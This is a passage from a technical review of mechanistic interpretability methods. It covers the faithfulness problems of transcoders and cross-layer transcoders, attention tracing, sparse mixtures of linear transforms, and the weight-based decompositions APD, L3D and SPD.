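The main worry about transcoders is that they may reproduce a layer's output by a mechanism the layer does not use. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) explains this with the example of two programs that both sort any list correctly, one by swapping neighbouring entries and the other by splitting the list and merging the halves. Olah thinks researchers, himself included, underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE only describes what an activation contains, so a clumsy dictionary makes the network harder to understand but does not misrepresent how it works. A transcoder describes a computation, so it can be wrong about how the output was produced even when its latents are interpretable and its error is tiny.

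A single-layer transcoder can differ only to a limited extent from the layer's own computation, because it has just one nonlinear step to get from the layer's real input to its real output. Olah compares this to making two sorting programs match their memory contents after every step, which would probably force them to be the same program. But a transcoder can have a low error and still be made of different parts from the layer. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a testbed with known ground truth, a transcoder had a normalised error of 0.01, yet its output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. The SAE's decoder vectors did worse, at 0.465.

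### Memorising a repeated input

The network in Olah's example takes the absolute value of each entry of its input, using two neurons per entry:

$$|x_i|=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each entry in the data is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. For an entry of 0.6, the network's two neurons output 0.6 and 0. For −0.6, they output 0 and 0.6. A transcoder trained on this data with a tanh penalty learns almost exactly the same solution as the network.

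Olah then replaced 5% of the training data with copies of a single input, $p$, which has ones in its first three entries and zeros everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra latent, which adds this to the output:

$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p^\top x-b)$$

The latent detects $p$ and outputs the correct answer for it. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 1 and $b$ is 2. On the repeated input, $p^\top x$ is 3, so the latent has an activity of 1 and outputs $p$, which is its own absolute value. If only one of the first three entries is nonzero, $p^\top x$ is at most 1 and the latent stays off.

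The network treats $p$ like any other input, so the memorising latent describes something the network does not do. Training favours this latent because it lowers the sparsity penalty. The network's own solution needs three active latents for $p$, for a total penalty of 3 × tanh(1), or about 2.28. The memorising latent replaces all three by writing a vector of length √3, for a penalty of tanh(√3), or about 0.94.

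The latents for the first three entries now have to stay off when the input is $p$, and Olah found that they had rotated to do this. Suppose the latent for $x_1$ reads $x_1-\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_3$, and the latents for $x_2$ and $x_3$ change likewise. All three are off on $p$, and each still gives the right answer when its own entry is the only nonzero one. But if the input starts with (1, 1, 0), the transcoder's output starts with (0.5, 0.5, 0), while the network's starts with (1, 1, 0).

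How much the transcoder memorised depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty. Language models probably memorise some text too, and a latent for that text would be accurate. But it is hard to tell whether the network or the transcoder did the memorising.

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a tiny change in each input on each output. On $p$, the Jacobians for the first three entries are

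$$J_{\text{network}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{transcoder}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each output depends only on its own input in the network, but equally on all three inputs in the transcoder. Olah added a term to the training loss that penalises the difference between the matrices describing these dependencies. Calculating the full matrices would take far too much compute for a real model, so he multiplied each by random vectors and compared the results, which is equivalent on average. The memorising latent disappeared, but the latents for the three entries remained slightly rotated.

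Matching the Jacobian might not work as well in a real model. A transcoder could do it with latents that have large weights but are barely active, and some penalties would do little to discourage this. A perfect match might also be undesirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian includes small effects from those other things, which a good transcoder should probably ignore. Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

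### Skipping a step

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a latent that reads at an early layer can also write to the output of a much later one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed at the ICML 2026 conference, argues that training favors CLTs that use such connections to skip intermediate steps in the network's computation.

The researchers built a small network by hand. Its inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each +1 or −1, and it determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

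$$\begin{aligned}e&=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f&=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g&=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h&=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)\end{aligned}$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The sum of the four values is 2 only if both pairs differ, so $i$ is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise.

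Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with 32 latents per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs with a strong enough sparsity penalty, reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer latent. One of these CLTs used eight first-layer latents. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four handled the cases in which a pair matched. The CLT had turned a two-step circuit into a one-step lookup table. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network found the second step, and its second-layer encoder read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

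An intervention would reveal the difference. Erasing the four intermediate values between the layers would make the network always answer no. According to the CLT's circuit, erasing them should change nothing, because they don't influence the answer.

The incentive comes from the penalty on joined decoder length, which is smaller for one latent that writes to many layers than for separate latents at each layer. This difference is meant to merge layers that only amplify the same information, but it applies equally when a later layer computes something new from what an earlier layer wrote. If the CLT has a fixed number of active latents instead of a penalty, the extra decoder vectors are not penalized at all.

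The penalty applies to the latents that are active on an input, not to the size of the dictionary, so it doesn't rule out a lookup table, even though a table usually needs many more entries than a multi-step circuit needs parts. The table here is also tiny because there are only 16 inputs. The researchers acknowledge that such shortcuts may not be feasible for a language model, whose inputs are much more varied.

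They suggest penalising each layer's decoder vectors separately, or letting latents write only to the next few layers, but had not tested either change. In an online discussion of the work, someone who had tried separate penalties on Qwen 3 reported that they made little difference to how active latents were distributed across layers.

Another participant wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the network gave different outputs, because he thought faithfulness was about behaviour outside the training data. One of the researchers replied that even matching outputs on every input would not show that the two took the same steps. For example, one model might multiply numbers by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school, and both could give the same answer for every pair of numbers. The participant answered that he cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong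 predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

His view is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict a model's behaviour, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to change the model or find out whether it follows the reasoning it writes down. The two multiplying models would also respond differently if an experimenter changed a number halfway through the calculation. Interventions are therefore a stronger test than new inputs, especially if they remove parts in any combination, as some weight-based methods do.

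### Signs in real models

Nobody has a list of the true circuits in a language model, so the researchers looked for indirect signs that CLTs skip steps. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. When they trained per-layer transcoders under otherwise matching conditions, the number of active latents stayed about the same from layer to layer.

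Zhuo and colleagues found a milder version of this in Qwen3 8B. Their CLT used more latents in the first few layers than the difficulty of those layers would suggest, including 13.8 in layer 3. It used very few in the last layers, partly because earlier latents had already reconstructed some of the output there. Zhuo and colleagues also attribute this to how easily early latents can write to later layers. But the CLT still used the most latents in the middle layers, as did their CLT with a sparsity penalty. So the concentration in the first layer of GPT-2 does not seem to be universal.

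In cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graphs of Gemma 2 2B, latents in the first two layers made nearly all of the positive contribution to the predicted token, whereas in per-layer transcoder graphs all layers contributed similar shares. This difference alone is weak evidence that the CLT circuit departs from the model's own computation, because a CLT that correctly merged a chain of amplifying latents would also move their contribution to an early layer.

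A more informative case study uses the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, one group of late latents promotes forms of "sell", and another promotes present-tense verbs in general. The present-tense latents also activated on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained lists of such verbs, and on none of 20 controls. Steering against these latents changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. The researchers found no counterpart to these latents in the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph, where the late latents connected mostly to latents in the first two layers.

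Someone reading the per-layer graph would conclude that Gemma uses general grammar and adds a small correction for the memorised text, while someone reading the CLT graph would conclude that it just looks up the text. The steering results favour the first account because they show that the verb latents correspond to something that affects the model's behaviour in several contexts. But the researchers acknowledge that the CLT graph could be right in this case, and that the per-layer transcoders could have introduced intermediate structure that Gemma doesn't use.

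Per-layer transcoders can also differ from the network's own computation. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the Jacobians of a transcoder and the MLP at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The cosine similarity was only about 0.3, compared with 0.58 for Olah's two matrices above. Nearly all of that similarity came from what they call neuron features, which are latents whose encoder and decoder closely match those of a single neuron. These latents alone scored about 0.3, and all the others together scored about 0.05. In most of their tests with different random seeds, the majority of the latents that reappeared were also neuron features.

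In 13 open transcoders, neuron features made up roughly half of the active latents in late layers, so much of what transcoders find there was already available in the neurons. Transcoders also find interpretable latents that match no single neuron, such as those for particular two-word phrases, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the network really represents them. Their Jacobian comparison covers only tiny changes to the input, and if Olah is right about superposition, even an ideal transcoder would not score 1.

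They also looked briefly at two open CLTs. The more a latent relied on its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled a neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a faithful CLT could equally show this pattern, because a feature that several layers compute together would not match a single neuron.

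These studies show one way a CLT circuit can misrepresent the network's computation, and they give some evidence that this happens in real models. They do not measure how often it happens, because researchers would first need a set of language model circuits that they had already worked out by another method.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Attribution graphs hold each attention head's pattern fixed, so they cannot show why a head attended to a particular token, which is sometimes the main thing to explain. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph connects latents for the earlier "Sally" directly to the output "Sally", which explains almost nothing. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

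Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of it. Before a head decides how to divide its attention, it computes a score for each pair of tokens. If $x_q$ is the activation at the token that attends and $x_k$ is the activation at a token it might attend to, the score is

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\;v_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j+\dots$$

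Here $W_{QK}$ is a matrix made from the head's weights, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activities of latents at the two tokens, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are those latents' directions. The remaining terms come from offsets and reconstruction errors. Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of latents, so researchers can see which pairs made the head attend. If each token has 100 active latents, there are 10,000 pairs, and researchers sort their terms by size.

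Researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge of the graph. Tracing these heads is impractical with transcoders, because a connection across several layers can pass through any chain of heads. With ten heads per layer and the option of bypassing each layer, there are 11⁵, or about 161,000, routes through five layers. Kamath and colleagues instead used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge spans one layer and can pass through only one head at a time. However, this makes effects through the MLP layers nonlinear again, a problem transcoders had solved.

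In the Aunt Sally example, the method identified heads that attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents at the "Sally" token from only the calculation of these heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. Other heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching first names with the titles before them.

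A more surprising case was how the model answered whether a banana is yellow. It sent similar information from the "banana" token whether the question contained "yellow" or "red", but through different heads. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and promotes "Yes", while another attends to it when the colour does not fit and promotes "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Replacing a "yellow" latent with a "red" one in the input to the heads' attention scores flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. A graph with frozen attention would miss this mechanism, because the difference between the two answers lies mainly in where the heads attend.

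The method explains attention scores but not the final attention pattern, which depends on how each token's score compares with the others. A token may receive most of a head's attention only because something lowered the other tokens' scores, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. Error nodes also leave gaps in the explanation. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues traced its choice to heads that attend to tokens with active "correct answer" latents, but because of error nodes they could not trace much of how the model had determined which answer was correct.

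The multitoken transcoder, described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, substitutes for an attention layer by predicting its output from the activations at all the tokens. Each latent has its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Some weight-based methods need no such substitute because they decompose the attention matrices themselves.

### Linear maps as units

Some of the trouble with transcoders comes from the shape of their latents. A latent always writes in the same direction, and only the amount varies. This is why transcoders represent addition with tables of specific cases, even if the network uses something more like a rotation. In a 2025 update from Anthropic, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, proposed a replacement, the MOLT, whose units are small linear maps:

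$$f(x)=\sum_t\phi(e_t^\top x-b_t)\;U_tV_t\,x$$

The first factor determines whether transform $t$ is active and how strongly, and $\phi$ keeps most transforms off. When transform $t$ is active, $V_t$ reduces the input to a short list of numbers and $U_t$ turns that list into an output. The length of the list is the transform's rank. One transform can therefore do different things to different inputs. For example, a rank-two transform that is active on the phrase "two days from" could rotate any of the seven days on the weekday circle to the right answer, without a lookup table.

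The mixtures of linear transforms (MOLTs) trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku used transforms with ranks from 32 to 512, with twice as many transforms each time the rank halved. The smallest MOLTs gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. On Anthropic's 18-layer research model, the MOLTs' Jacobians were substantially closer to the MLP's than the transcoders' were. Transcoders seemed to get worse on this measure as they grew, while MOLTs were more stable.

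These comparisons somewhat favor MOLTs. The researchers matched the total number of parameters, but they counted an active transform as one unit, the same as an active latent. A latent adds a single direction to the Jacobian, while a transform of rank 512 can add 512. MOLTs do give a better match, but each unit is also much bigger and harder to understand.

Researchers can often tell when a transform is active, for example on full stops or on Spanish text, but it is less clear what the transform does to its input. Some transforms perform recognisable operations, but others appear redundant, such as a "France" transform that maps a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. A MOLT changes the unit of computation but keeps activation features as the unit of representation. It does not itself list the features its transforms act on, so Lindsey and colleagues intend it for use alongside SAEs.

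A MOLT is also still a substitute model that, like a transcoder, learns to copy the MLP's output. Its Jacobian matches the MLP's better than a transcoder's does, but the researchers measured this after training, which did not require it. Another set of transforms might copy the output just as well, and the method doesn't tie any of them to the network's actual weights.

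## Mechanisms as vectors in parameter space

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which divides up a network's weights instead of training a substitute for them. Around the same time, Apollo explained its doubts about activations in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*.

### Structure that belongs to the data

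The Apollo post gives the example of a network that computes a function of two numbers, $x$ and $y$. In all the data, the points $(x, y)$ lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. Its activations are transformations of its inputs, so they lie on a curve too. An SAE could cover that curve with latents that each respond to a recognisable set of inputs. A researcher who studied these latents would be learning about a pattern in the data that the network never learned. The post argues that this should be common, because real data contains far more regularities than a network of limited size can learn to use.

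Even if the network does use the curve, an SAE may divide it in the wrong places. The SAE might split the curve into 500 short stretches, while the network uses 100 directions. Most of these directions would cover longer stretches than the SAE's latents do, but a few would cover much shorter ones, at points that matter for later layers. The activations alone are not enough to identify those points.

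Looking at two layers instead of one does not always help. A commenter described an MLP layer that rotates the plane containing the curve. A transcoder trained to predict the rotated points from the original ones could still learn a separate latent for each stretch of the curve, even though one small matrix fully describes what the layer does. The post's defenders agreed that ordinary transcoders have this problem.

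The best reply accepts these examples but argues that researchers can keep activations as their starting point and add information about how the network uses them. In the earlier example of ten neurons that together approximate x², one commenter found the important direction from the gradients, which measure how much the output would change for a small change in each neuron. These gradients all point along the one direction that the output matrix reads. Apollo's side answered that using facts about the computation to choose the units concedes the point, since the post was only about activations studied in isolation. They also agreed that the post contained no conclusive argument.

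The post therefore makes a good case against decomposing one layer's activations alone, but a weaker one for switching to weights. Using weights is one of three remedies it lists. The others are using gradients or activations from more layers, and making better guesses about what form the units take. Braun and colleagues make the positive case for weights.

### What counts as a mechanism

All the weights of a network can go into one long list of $N$ numbers. This list is a vector, $\theta^*$, in what researchers call parameter space. APD writes it as a sum of $C$ parameter components, each of which is also a list of $N$ numbers:

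$$\theta^*=\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_c$$

Training builds everything a network can do into this vector, so Braun and colleagues think it natural to look for mechanisms in the same space. They also set four requirements for any space of mechanisms and argue that parameter space meets them:

- It should range from doing everything the network does to doing nothing. The full weight vector does the former, the zero vector does the latter, and a mechanism lies somewhere in between.
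- A mechanism should not have to line up with single neurons, attention heads or layers.
- The space should allow for superposition, including networks that compute more functions than they have neurons.
- Mechanisms should be able to work on multidimensional features, such as the weekday circle.

They give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may belong to many neurons in several layers, but together they form a single vector in parameter space. Changing the weights along that vector should change the output on inputs that require the fact, while setting that part of the weights to zero should make no difference on other inputs.

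APD chooses among the possible sums by requiring the components to have three properties. They must be faithful, meaning that they add up to the original weights, which is a stricter requirement than matching the network's behaviour. They must be minimal, so that only a few are needed to reproduce the output on any one input. Each must also be simple, meaning that it involves few directions and few layers.

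Lee Sharkey, who originated the idea of decomposing the weights, wrote most of the paper's discussion. It defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. By this definition, "cat or car" would be a feature only if the network had a mechanism dedicated to cats and cars together. The discussion also suggests that an SAE's "Einstein" latent points partly in the direction of physics because the network applies its physics mechanisms to activations along that direction. The paper's experiments do not test this explanation.

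### The shortest description

Minimality and simplicity both follow from preferring the shortest description, known as the minimum description length principle. Here, the description has to specify which components the network used on an input and how strongly each affected the output.

Suppose there are 1,024 components and recording the strength of each takes 8 bits. Recording all the strengths takes 8,192 bits. If only five components matter, naming those five at 10 bits each and recording their strengths takes 5 × (10 + 8) = 90 bits.

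A component may also be more complicated than one direction read and one direction written. The number of such pairs that a matrix needs is its rank. If $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ in weight matrix $l$, and $\alpha$ is the number of bits for each strength, the description length for an input $x$ is

$$L(x)=\sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x}\Big(\log_2 C+\alpha\sum_{l}\text{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big)$$

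This formula also determines when two pieces should count as one mechanism. With the numbers above, an input that uses two rank-one pieces takes 36 bits to describe if they are separate components, but 26 if they are a single rank-two component, which needs only one name. An input that uses only one of the pieces takes 8 bits more with the combined component than with separate ones. Merging them therefore shortens the description overall if more than about 44% of the inputs that use either piece use both.

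That threshold depends on $\alpha$, which researchers treat as an adjustable setting for how finely APD divides the network, much like an SAE's dictionary size. If $\alpha$ is very large, every component ends up with rank one. If it is zero, all the components merge and the decomposition returns the whole network. Braun and colleagues argue that APD is still less prone to feature splitting, because a transcoder can always add narrower latents for an operation that is a single linear map, whereas adding a parameter component must leave the components' sum unchanged. They expect APD to represent such a map with one component, but by their formula this holds only if $\alpha$ is not too large.

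The components found by decomposing the weights still depend on the data. Suppose two unrelated circuits respond to properties that always occur together in the training data. The shortest description merges them into one component, even though either circuit could run without the other on different inputs.

### How APD finds components

Neither the number of active components nor the rank of a matrix changes smoothly, so gradient-based training cannot minimise the description length directly. APD approximates both.

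On each input, it first runs the original network and estimates how much each component matters. An exact answer would require running the network with every possible combination of components removed. APD instead uses the gradient, which here gives the effect on an output of a small change in each weight. Multiplying the gradient by a component estimates the effect of removing that component, and APD averages the squares of these estimates over the $d$ outputs:

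$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x,\theta^*)\cdot P_c\Big)^2}$$

Here $f_o$ is the network's $o$-th output and $A_c(x)$ is the component's attribution. APD keeps only the components with the highest attributions. It sets the number to keep for a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active components than others.

Next, APD adds up the selected components to get a new set of weights, $\kappa(x)$, and runs the network again with those weights. Training adjusts the components to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

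$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}&=\Big\lVert\theta^*-\sum_cP_c\Big\rVert^2\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}&=D\big(f(x,\theta^*),\,f(x,\kappa(x))\big)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}&=\sum_{c\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p
\end{aligned}$$

The first loss makes the components add up to the network's weights. In the second, $D$ measures the difference between the outputs of the two runs. The third adds up powers of the singular values $\lambda$ of each active component's matrices, a quantity related to the Schatten norm. A power below 1 favours matrices of low rank, meaning those with few nonzero singular values. With $p=0.9$, for instance, singular values of 2 and 0 give a penalty of 1.87, while 1 and 1 give 2.

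A parameter component is active when it affects the network's output, which researchers can find out only by running the network first. A transcoder latent, by contrast, is active when its input exceeds a threshold.

In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the second run to match the original network's activations, because they worried that the selected components might otherwise produce the right outputs by a different computation.

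### Three toy networks

The researchers tested APD on networks small enough that they thought they knew the true mechanisms. The first network was Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, which compresses its features with a matrix $W$. Each column of $W$ belongs to one feature and matters only when that feature is present. The natural mechanisms are therefore matrices that each contain one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere.

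APD recovered the directions of the true columns almost exactly. The average cosine similarity between the true columns and the best-matching columns in the components was 0.998 with five features in two dimensions, and 0.996 with 40 features in ten dimensions. But the components' columns were only about 89% and 94% of the true length, respectively, probably because each component also included small amounts of other mechanisms. Standard matrix factorizations, such as singular value decomposition, could find at most two parts in the smaller network and ten in the larger one.

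Each recovered component reads one feature and writes one direction in the compressed space, so the decomposition also yields the overlapping activation directions that an SAE would be used to find.

The second network has 100 inputs, each nonzero 1% of the time, and has to output $x_i+\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each input $x_i$. Its 1,000-dimensional residual stream carries $x_i$ to the output, so its single MLP layer has to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues call this compressed computation. They started with 130 components because some always stop being used during training. APD learned a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used the same neurons that the original network used for that function.

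To check that the components were separate, the researchers removed half of them at a time. The output barely changed when they kept the components for the inputs that were present, but the error rose sharply when they removed those as well. Some components also contained part of a second function, partly because of the limit on active components. With an average limit of 1.28 per input, APD sometimes spread one function over several components, while a limit of 1 left more components with two complete functions.

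The third network does the same task with the 50 neurons divided between two MLP layers. APD started with 200 components and again found one for each function, with weights in both layers, although more components combined two functions than before. Restricting components to rank one in each layer almost eliminated both kinds of error.

APD did worse on a hand-built network that computes four trigonometric functions, using ten neurons for each. Small changes in the training settings led to very different results, and even in the example the researchers chose to show, some weights were in the wrong component.

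### Doubts about compressed computation

The second experiment was supposed to show that APD can separate functions when a network computes more of them than it has neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, a 2025 project supervised from Apollo Research, found that the network probably doesn't compute more functions than it has neurons.

A network could compute 50 of the 100 functions perfectly and ignore the rest. Ignoring a function gives an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so ignoring half of them gives an average of 1/12, or about 0.083, per function. The trained network has a lower error than this, which had seemed to show that its neurons compute the functions jointly. But its 100 inputs enter the residual stream along random directions that are not quite at right angles, so each input leaks slightly into the outputs for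 the others. The MLP layer can lower the total error by correcting some of this leakage.

The trained network no longer beat the simple strategy when the project's researchers removed the leakage, and its advantage grew almost in proportion to the leakage as they added small amounts back. When they took a network trained with leakage and continued training it without, its error immediately rose to at least that of the simple strategy. They have not fully worked out how the network does its task, which is why the title includes "probably".

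APD still separated 100 overlapping sets of weights, which a neuron-by-neuron description could not do. But the experiment is no longer good evidence that APD can separate nonlinear functions computed in superposition. The two-layer network uses the same task and the same kind of random directions, so the same doubt probably applies to it, though the project tested only one layer. A follow-up in July 2026 reported that a similar network does seem to compute in superposition when the training loss uses the fourth power of the error instead of the square, so that network would be a better test of APD.

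### What parameter components assume

Braun and colleagues say that APD can recover a network's mechanisms only if those mechanisms combine by addition in parameter space. Components that sum to the network's weights aren't necessarily its mechanisms, as one of their examples shows. Suppose 99 of the components are specialist networks, each able to do one of the original network's tasks in its own way, and the hundredth is the original weights minus the sum of the other 99. The components sum exactly to the original weights, and a single component is always enough to reproduce the output, but the components may have nothing to do with how the original network works.

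To rule this out, the researchers require that removing the inactive components, partly or completely and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged. The specialists fail this test because restoring a few of the others would interfere with the one in use. But APD relies on the attributions instead of training for this requirement directly, and the researchers checked random combinations only afterwards, in networks where the test was practical. Beyond these networks, the best support for additivity is theoretical. Existing constructions for computing many functions in superposition build the weights by adding separate circuits, but nobody knows whether the weights of trained networks have the same structure.

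APD also assumes that a network uses only a few of its mechanisms on each input. The toy experiments cannot test this because the researchers made the inputs sparse, with each input value nonzero between 1% and 5% of the time. A language model might need some mechanisms for every token. APD could put these in a component that is always active, but if most of the network were like this, the decomposition would not make the network much easier to understand.

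Another assumption is that setting a component to zero removes only its mechanism. This holds best when the component's contribution is already irrelevant. If later layers have come to depend on a constant amount from the component, zeroing it will disrupt them even on inputs where it does nothing else.

A more practical problem is that the gradient measures only the effect of small changes. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens and scores one 10 higher than the other, entirely because of one component. The head then puts 99.995% of its attention on the higher-scoring token. Removing the component would reduce that to 50%, but the gradient implies a drop of less than 0.05 percentage points, because small changes in the scores make almost no difference when attention is this concentrated. Braun and colleagues mention this situation, called saturated attention, as a case where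 their attributions could fail.

The largest assumption is that networks consist of distinct mechanisms. The paper leaves this open, describing its goal as finding a network's mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist", and it leaves to future experiments whether additivity holds in realistic networks. Even if mechanisms exist, APD's measure of simplicity may not identify them correctly. Rank depends on how the network is divided into layers, so a computation spread over two layers can look more complicated than the same computation in one. The researchers wanted a method that doesn't depend on such details of architecture, and they concede that APD still does.

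### Why APD did not scale

In APD's basic form, every component can be as large as the whole network. With 1,000 components, a network of a million weights requires a billion stored numbers. Larger networks presumably also need more components, so in the worst case, memory grows with the square of the number of weights. Attributions also require a backward pass through the network for every output, so a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 backward passes for each prediction.

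The method was also fragile. Braun and colleagues often had to adjust its settings extensively, including the loss weights and, to a lesser extent, the number of active components, before APD found the right answer. For the smallest network, they also had to calculate attributions differently than in the other experiments. They found larger toy networks somewhat easier and attributed the difficulty of small ones to strong interference, but they concluded that APD in its current form was suitable only for toy models.

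They thought the method was still worth pursuing despite the compute it required. Components could be limited to low ranks or a few layers to reduce this, and training SAEs on every layer of a large model also takes a lot of compute. They also suggested learning how far each component can be removed on each input instead of estimating it from gradients, which later methods did.

### Decomposing gradients instead

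Another attempt to make the problem easier keeps the gradients and drops the requirement that the components add up to the weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, call this method L3D. For each input $x$, they pick another input at random and use its output, $y_r$, as a reference. They then calculate how a small change in each weight would move the network's output towards or away from the reference:

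$$g=\nabla_W D\big(f(x,W),\,y_r\big)\Big|_{W=W_0}$$

Here $D$ is the difference between the two outputs and $W_0$ is the network's actual weights. L3D trains a dictionary to rebuild these gradients, much as an SAE rebuilds activations:

$$\hat g=V^{\text{out}}\,\Lambda\,V^{\text{in}}g$$

The matrix $V^{\text{in}}$ gives each dictionary entry a strength, $\Lambda$ sets all but the largest strengths to zero, and $V^{\text{out}}$ turns the remaining strengths back into a gradient. Each entry is a direction in parameter space, which the researchers call a subnetwork. They restrict subnetworks to low ranks to save memory. Training minimises the length of $g-\hat g$ relative to the length of $g$.

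Chrisman and colleagues tried L3D on four kinds of toy network:

| Toy network | Subnetworks | Reconstruction error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five features stored in two dimensions | 5 | 19% | One subnetwork per feature |
| Ten inputs, with outputs that mix them | 10 | 6.4% | One per input |
| 30 inputs that occur in groups of five | 8 | Similar for ranks one and five | One per group, with the surplus unused |
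| Squares of five inputs, four hidden layers | 5 | 32% | One per input |

The subnetworks in the second network share weights, but the researchers could still read the mixing coefficients from them fairly accurately ($r^2$ of 0.92). The error for the squares is high partly because a limit on active subnetworks allowed only half a subnetwork per input on average. Moving the network's weights along one of these subnetworks changed the corresponding output a lot and the others little, though larger moves had noticeable effects on the others too.

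A subnetwork is a direction in which changing the weights would matter, not necessarily a piece of the weights. Its sign is arbitrary, and the method does not determine how far to move the weights along it to switch a mechanism off. In the network that stores five features, moving them far enough switched off a computation, but Chrisman and colleagues warn that this is less straightforward in more complicated networks.

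Because L3D does not require its subnetworks to add up to the network's weights, it also loses one of APD's main advantages. If the three networks in the earlier picture-and-caption example differ only in the two weights that read the colour, their gradients on the matching data are identical, and L3D would give all three the same subnetworks. APD would have to give them different components, since the components must add up to each network's weights.

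Chrisman and colleagues also applied L3D to single blocks of two real networks. They divided one attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories into 100 subnetworks. One had its largest effect after the word "Thank", where it affected the score for "you", and another affected which name followed "Lily and". They found most of the subnetworks interpretable, but the reconstruction error was 40%. In a block of an image classifier, the error was lower, at 23%, but 40% of the subnetworks were never active and many of the others were harder to understand.

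The researchers identified what these subnetworks do from the inputs they affected most and the outputs they changed, much as people label latents. They did not test the labels by changing the weights of either real network. In their discussion, they ask whether a circuit is any more informative than the features it computes if nobody can describe more than its end results.

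## Finding parameter components by ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed the main practical problems with Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD): its high memory use, its preset number of active components and its reliance on gradients. Like APD, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) requires the components to add up to the network's weights and only a few of them to matter on any input. But its components are much smaller, and it identifies which ones matter by removing them.

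### Rank-one pieces and random removal

SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents:

$$W^l\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top$$

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of the incoming activation with $V_c^l$ and outputs $U_c^l$ multiplied by the result. A transcoder latent also reads from one direction and writes to one, but a subcomponent has no threshold of its own because the network's nonlinearities stay in place.

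A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns. This is necessary for superposition, where a layer with two dimensions may store five features.

SPD's subcomponents take up little memory. A matrix of 768 by 3,072 has about 2.4 million entries, but each of its subcomponents can be stored as 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. Storing 3,072 subcomponents takes about 12 million numbers, whereas the same number of full-sized components would take over 7 billion for this matrix alone. SPD also needs no penalty on complicated components, since every subcomponent has the lowest possible rank and belongs to a single matrix.

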